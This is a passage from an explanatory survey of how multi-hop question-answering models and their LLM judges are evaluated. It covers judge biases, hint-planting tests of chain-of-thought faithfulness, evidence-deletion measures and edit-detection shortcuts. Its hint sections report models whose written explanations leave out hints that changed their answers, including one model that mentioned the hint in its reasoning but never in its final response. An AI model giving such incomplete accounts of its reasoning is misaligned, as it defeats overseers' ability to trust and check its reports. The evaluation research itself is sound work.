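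*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a bias that is more serious for this purpose, which it calls "fallacy oversight". A judge may ignore errors in the steps and look only at whether the result is correct. Such a judge would pass the Gossard argument, the kind of response that an evaluator of reasoning wants to catch. One precaution is to hide the final answer and the reference from the judge while it checks the steps.

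Well-written reasoning can also mislead a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept an image, a question and an answer the same and varied only the explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as deliberately persuasive ones.

Letting the judge look up the evidence helps less than one might expect. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge had to decide whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but failed the agent because a note attributed to an expert wrongly reported a problem. Without the note, the judge passed the agent.

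Using several judges is at best a partial remedy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same errors, even when different companies had built them. A panel of such models may therefore all agree on a wrong verdict. People should check a sample of the verdicts, including enough flawed derivations to estimate how many the judge misses.

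### Cues that the reasoning leaves out

Even a perfect judge could only establish that the written steps are valid, not that the model used them. For example, *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled responses as written by an expert, an ordinary person or a language model, or as old or new. The labels changed the verdicts, but the judges' own explanations often did not mention them.

A common experiment tests for this by planting a cue:

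1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the written explanations acknowledge the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models this way. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

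Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended little on their size, but it varied more with the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints attributed to unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor and 35.5% of those that presented the option as the model's own earlier choice.

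The measured rate at which models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the judging method. For the main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to other judges, which gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4's judgements gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. A model can mention the professor and then claim to have reached the same answer independently, and a keyword search would count that as acknowledgement.

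Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model, so neither number should be treated as a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. Models sometimes change their answer to a hard question when the wording of the prompt changes at all, and Young did not include a control with an irrelevant sentence. This would matter most for the hint about a previous choice, which produced only 650 switches. But chance can hardly explain thousands of switches to one particular wrong option.

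An evaluator's conclusion also depends on which text they read. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their final responses did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its final responses, so someone who read only the final responses would have concluded that the model ignored the hint.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

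Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these experiments do not distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. No short text can list everything that influenced a model, so omitting a hint does not prove that the stated steps played no part in its answer.

They applied other tests to explanations that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole explanation with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model, so in those cases the model had been using the explanation. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through an explanation that never mentions the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to write an argument for option B, and that argument might then lead it to choose B. The explanation would then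 contain steps the model used but omit the hint that led it to write them.

Their other main argument is weaker. They had models write many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. If n explanations lead to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes a mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

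where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, one model came close to 0.9 with 16 explanations. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that single explanations are often just incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its explanations would also reach 0.9 with 16 tries, since 1 − 0.87^16 is about 0.89. A user normally reads one explanation, and 87% of the time it would leave the hint out. For the two other types of hint they tried, more attempts made little difference.

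### What a valid derivation is worth

A valid derivation is useful even if the model did not use it to reach its answer. A mathematician may guess a theorem years before finding a proof, and the proof is still valid. If a reader can confirm each step of a derivation for Malfunkshun in the two paragraphs, the answer is justified, even if the model wrote the derivation after choosing the answer.

This reply addresses much of the worry about planted hints, because those hints pointed to wrong options. Any argument for a wrong option must contain a false fact or a bad inference, unless the answer key is wrong. A reader who carefully checks each step can in principle find that error without knowing about the hint. In practice, plausible explanations can mislead judges who skip this check.

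The reply does not help predict what the model will do next. Suppose two models write the same correct derivation for Malfunkshun, one after reading the paragraphs and the other from memory. If an editor then changed the band named in the paragraphs, the first model would change its answer, but the second might not.

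## Testing whether the answer depends on the evidence

An evaluator can also change the passages and ask the question again. This check doesn't use the model's written reasoning, so it works equally well on models that write none and those whose reasoning is unfaithful.

### Removing one hop at a time

In September 2026, Tao and colleagues used this check on three current models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. Their procedure for each question is:

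1. Give the model all the passages and record whether its answer is right.
2. Remove the evidence for one hop and ask again. Put it back, and do the same for every other hop.
3. As a control, remove a similar amount of background text that the question does not need.

The behavioural necessity rate (BNR) summarises the result:

share for one question = removals that make the model fail / removals tried

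BNR = average share over the questions the model got right with all the text

Suppose a model answers the Malfunkshun question correctly with all the text. It answers "Pearl Jam" without the evidence from the *Return to Olympus* article, but still answers "Malfunkshun" without the evidence from the Mother Love Bone article. One of the two removals made it fail, so the share is 0.5. The model also answers a four-hop question correctly with all the text and fails after one of the four removals, so that share is 0.25. BNR is the average of the two shares, (0.5 + 0.25) / 2, or 37.5%. Pooling the six removals would give 2 / 6, or 33.3%, because the four-hop question would count for more. BNR excludes questions that the model gets wrong with all the text.

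The table gives averages for the three models, in percent. The last two rows are for datasets to which other researchers had added false chains of evidence.

| Questions | Right with all text | Right with one hop removed | Right with background removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (300) | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (300) | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue (790) | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 | 27.4 |
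| FalseCoTQA (300) | 63.8 | 36.3 | 59.9 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors (300) | 87.8 | 44.8 | 86.4 | 48.9 |

On HotpotQA, correct answers survived about five removals out of six. The three models hardly differed, with rates from 15.6% to 17.2%.

BNR is 16.6%, slightly higher than the 14.2% loss implied by the fall in accuracy from 81.2 to 69.7. The two rates differ because the 69.7 includes about two points from questions that the models got wrong with all the text and right with less of it. Models' answers therefore vary somewhat for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and the control measures this variation by removing background text instead of a hop. On MuSiQue, 2% to 3% of correct answers became wrong in the control, against 24% to 27% when a hop was missing, so nearly all of the effect comes from the evidence itself.

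### Why the rates are so low

Part of the explanation is what Tao and colleagues removed. For MuSiQue they removed a whole paragraph, but for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA they removed only the marked sentences under one article title. They left unmarked sentences in place, even ones that a reader needs, such as the sentence that connects the two games in the question about the sequel to *Flashback*.

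Guessing also limits the rate, because a comparison question with two options has an expected share of only about 0.5, even for a model that relies entirely on the text. Such questions make up about half of 2WikiMultiHopQA. If the sample has the same mix, its BNR could not go much above 75%. That is still far above 17.0%, so guessing between two options explains only a small part of the low rate.

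Memory probably accounts for a larger part. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the questions without any passages. GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer to 41% of HotpotQA questions, 35% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 27% of MuSiQue questions. Fang and colleagues attribute such answers to memorisation. That explanation is too simple for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where a model that knew nothing could get about 25% by guessing on the comparison questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 24%. MuSiQue's chained questions rarely offer a choice of two answers, and Qwen2.5-7B got only 9% of them right, so GPT-4o's 27% more likely comes from recall.

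Fang and colleagues also kept the passages unchanged and reworded HotpotQA questions so that the original answer should no longer be right. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did so 13% of the time. Careless reading could produce the same error, but the results at least show that a model given the right text does not always follow it.

Evaluators have two simple ways to reduce how often models answer from memory. They can drop the questions that models answer without the text, as *RECON* (2026) does for a benchmark of long-context memory. Three models tried its 1,604 questions without the text and were allowed to abstain. *RECON* removed every question that at least two of them answered correctly, which left 1,414, though a newer model may know the answers to some of those. Evaluators can also ask about events that happened after a model's training.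 Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024. Three older models scored 28% to 33% without passages, close to the 25% expected by chance. Such a dataset loses its value once developers train models on later text.

### What a low rate does not show

A low BNR shows that the models did not need the evidence, but not that they reasoned badly. Like Trivedi and colleagues' probe for disconnected reasoning, BNR gives a model no credit for remembering a missing fact and combining it correctly with the text, and counts this the same as a lucky guess.

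An answer that comes wholly from memory may still involve a chain of reasoning, and a deletion test cannot show whether it does. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that models sometimes form an internal representation of the bridge entity before they answer, and sometimes go straight from the question to the answer by a learned association.

Whether using memory is a fault depends on the task. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) gives a search agent extra credit for using its own knowledge if it also searched and reached the right answer in no more hops than the reference path. That is reasonable for a research assistant, but a model reading a contract should answer from the contract, so a low BNR is a warning in that case.

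The instructions also affect the results. Tao and colleagues told the models to answer from the passages and to give only the answer, which left them no permitted way to report missing evidence. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) treats such a report as the right response. In its example, the passage with Mara Lin's birthplace is deleted, but the remaining text still identifies her as the founder of a museum. A trained agent that had named her birth city before the deletion now replies that the evidence identifies the founder but not her birthplace. If Tao and colleagues had allowed replies of this kind, some of the surviving answers would probably have disappeared and BNR would have risen.

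A model can be sensitive to evidence even when deleting it does not change the answer. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted a supporting sentence from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA passages and, separately, an equally long sentence from the same paragraph that was not marked as supporting. For four small open models, they compared the scores each model gave to every possible first word of its answer before and after each deletion. Among pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer, deleting the supporting sentence shifted the scores more in 82.7% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This does not show that the models used the supporting sentence as a step in an argument, since a relevant sentence could also just make certain words more likely.

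### Rebuilding questions so that every hop matters

Tao and colleagues then tried to close the alternative routes. Starting from the same 790 MuSiQue questions, they used language models to:

1. Replace the entities in the question, the evidence and the answer with invented ones, keeping the relations between them.
2. Split some facts into two statements that are useful only together. One says that a manuscript has entry E7 in a catalogue, and the other that entry E7 is on display at Harbor Museum.
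3. Add a competing path for each hop, which has the same types of entity but a relation that does not fit the question, and which leads to a different answer.
4. Write all of this into the original passages, which remain as background.

In the example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum. Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. A reader can no longer answer by picking the only museum in the text, and has to know which relative the question is about.

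BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Tao and colleagues fixed the set of questions before running any deletion tests, so they did not get the 94.4% by selecting questions that gave good results. BNR also rose by 67 to 70 points on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so a change in which questions the models could answer does not explain the rise.

The three models were tested on partial versions of 73 questions to see what each change contributed. The figures are percentages averaged across the models. A strict competing path departs from the correct relation only at the hop it targets, while a flexible one may do so later.

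| Version | Accuracy | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented entities, no competing paths | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| With flexible competing paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| With strict competing paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| With both | 82.8 | 91.3 |

The second row is the most informative. Models cannot remember which museum displays an invented manuscript, yet they still named the museum after 42% of the removals, so they must have found it by some other route in the text. Memory therefore explains only part of the low rates on the original questions, and shortcuts of the kind that Min and colleagues described in 2019 still work for current models.

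### What the rebuilding costs

The new questions are harder. On the full set of 790, Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.5% and Qwen 3.7 Max's from 86.1% to 68.5%. Older models did much worse. GPT-4o fell from 62.6% to 17.8% on the 353 questions that allowed a comparison. Between 64% and 70% of the current models' wrong answers matched the answer at the end of a competing path, so the competing paths, rather than clumsy writing, seem to cause most of the errors.

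Removing background text made 7% to 10% of correct answers wrong, compared with 2% to 3% for the original questions. These rates are much lower than the 94% that fail when a hop is missing, but they mean that not every failure is due to the lost hop.

The same method produced 216 questions about long documents, with up to about 575,000 tokens of text. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 5, answered 82.6% of them correctly, and the weakest, Kimi K2.6, answered 26.1%. When the new questions were put in multiple-choice format, the models' scores spanned 59 points, compared with no more than 14 points on the multiple-choice questions Tao and colleagues had started from. BNR was between 96% and 98% for the three models tested, but these models answered few questions correctly to begin with, and Qwen's rate is based on only about 58 questions.

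For long documents without marked evidence, Tao and colleagues used a cruder test. They removed a random fifth of the text three times. An answer that depended on exactly one place in the document would remain correct after all three removals with probability 0.8³, or 51%. On LongBench v2, the existing benchmark that supplied the questions, 75% to 82% of correct answers remained correct. Many of these answers evidently do not depend on any single place, although lucky guesses among the four options also raise the figure.

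### What a high rate does not show

A high BNR shows that the model's success depends on each piece of evidence, but not that its steps are valid. Suppose a model mistakes Evan Hale's son for his brother, but still connects him to *Winter Letters* and then connects *Winter Letters* to Harbor Museum. Its answer would fail if any one of the three facts were removed, so its share for this question would be 1 even though one of its steps is false.

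Competing paths also make a model more likely to fail when a hop is missing. The correct path then has a gap while the wrong one may still be complete, so a model that must answer will tend to follow the wrong one. The failure therefore reflects the presence of other paths as well as the need for the missing fact.

An evaluator can learn more by changing a fact than by removing it, because a changed fact should lead to a specific new answer. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) also checks the written reasoning. It alters one claim so that the passages support a different answer. The model's steps must then stay the same until they use that claim, change there, and lead to the new answer. A model that answers from memory fails this test, as does one whose stated steps don't reflect the edit.

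Other researchers have built whole datasets from altered facts. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrote Wikipedia passages and found that GPT-4 got 53.1% of the new two-hop questions exactly right, compared with 69.9% of a sample from HotpotQA, though the new questions may simply be harder. For *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) gave MuSiQue questions fictional chains and false alternatives. Two models' exact match without passages then fell to zero, but the researchers warn that text written by a language model may contain new cues.

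### When the edit becomes the shortcut

In November 2026, *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues) tested for such cues. The systems it studied score whether a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question, rather than answering it. A good system should give a lower score when the chain of evidence is broken. But if a benchmark's creators break chains by editing text, a system may learn to recognise the edited text rather than the broken chain.

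Their method uses three versions of each example. Applied to the question of when Radiohead's singer was born, with an invented replacement name, they would be:

| Version | Singer named in the band's article | Subject of the article with the birth date | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Thom Yorke | Thom Yorke | intact |
| Consistently edited | Daniel Reeve | Daniel Reeve | intact |
| Broken | Thom Yorke | Daniel Reeve | broken |

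For any two versions, let P(X > Y) be the share of examples in which a system scores version X above version Y, with ties counting as half. Then

ordinary score = P(original > broken)

chain effect = P(consistently edited > broken) − 0.5

edit effect = P(original > consistently edited) − 0.5

A system that follows the chain and ignores the editing would have a chain effect of 0.5 and an edit effect of 0. Han and colleagues define selectivity as the chain effect minus the size of the edit effect. The table shows results for three of their systems on 2,276 pairs of original and broken examples from HotpotQA. The probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activity, and the judges are language models with no special training.

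| System | Ordinary score | Chain effect | Edit effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.995 | 0.192 | 0.432 | −0.240 |
| Qwen3.8-27B as judge | 0.969 | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.018 |
| Gemma-4-31B as judge | 0.859 | 0.322 | 0.046 | 0.276 |

The probe has the best ordinary score and the worst selectivity. It reacts more strongly to a harmless edit than to a broken chain.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, because the consistently edited version has two altered passages and the broken version has one. A system that simply scores edited text lower would rate the broken version higher. When Han and colleagues edited two passages in each version, the probe's selectivity rose to −0.019 and the Qwen judge's to 0.171, so much of the probe's apparent failure came from the unequal number of edits.

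Han and colleagues found stronger evidence of the problem with a scorer that uses a language model to measure how probable each passage's wording is on its own, then adds up the results. It never compares two passages, so it cannot follow a chain. On 2,214 of the HotpotQA pairs, its ordinary score was 0.997, about as high as that of the best system they tested. It can succeed just by detecting improbable text, such as an article about Thom Yorke with someone else's name in it. They call the analysis exploratory because they had already seen other scores for these examples, but one such case is enough to prove that a near-perfect score is possible without reasoning across passages.

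Another test suggests that the systems do more than detect edits. It used two replacement names, with examples arranged so that every edited passage appeared equally often in intact and broken chains. A program that scores each passage separately and adds the results gets exactly 0, and the maximum is 0.5. All 11 systems scored between 0.308 and 0.484, so they were responding to whether the names in the two passages agreed. However, a program that only compares the two names gets the full 0.5, so these scores are far from proof of reasoning.

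Han and colleagues' claims about which systems do better have not held up. On MuSiQue, all the trained systems reacted more to edits than to broken chains, while the Qwen judge did the opposite. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most of the trained systems did not fit this pattern. On the 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, five of the six trained systems fitted it, but the criterion set in advance required all six. The judge's selectivity on those pairs was 0.018, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.042, which includes zero. The HotpotQA examples and the trained systems are not public, so outsiders cannot check the 0.997 directly. The MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA examples are public, as is a program for scoring them.

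### Which warnings apply to which test

Deleting evidence also leaves traces. On MuSiQue, a simple classifier using features such as word overlap and length scored 0.922 at telling original passages from ones with a hop removed, where chance is 0.5. It scored only 0.568 at telling originals from passages with a substituted name. The traces left by deletion are a problem for any test that asks a model to label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, including the one Trivedi and colleagues built by removing gold paragraphs. A model could give the right label because the remaining text has less to do with the question.

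This problem is much smaller for BNR, because the model has to give the answer, and detecting that a passage is missing does not reveal what it said. The risk in a deletion test is that damaged text confuses the model. The background control only partly addresses this, because removing sentences from the middle of a needed paragraph can leave "the band" or "he" with nothing to refer to, while removing an irrelevant passage does not cause this damage.

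Substitution can make the edited text stand out. In Tao and colleagues' rebuilt questions, the invented names could show a model where the evidence is. They reveal little when there are competing paths, because the wrong paths also contain invented names. In the version without competing paths, every invented name belongs to the right chain, which may help to explain why so many answers survived a removal. An evaluator could test for remaining cues by asking a scorer that reads one passage at a time to choose between the correct answer and the competing ones. If the scorer does better than chance, the wording reveals information about the answer.

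Replacing names with other real names adds another difficulty, because the edited text contradicts what a model learned in training. In an exploratory comparison on MuSiQue, the Qwen judge's edit effect was 0.102 with real names and zero with invented ones. Invented names are therefore safer, and every broken version should come with a consistently edited one.

Both kinds of test also need repeated runs. Han and colleagues found that processing the examples in different groups changed some of the judges' scores, in one case by 0.992 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they could not explain why. Most of Tao and colleagues' rates come from a single run of each condition, so a difference of a point or two between models on BNR means little.
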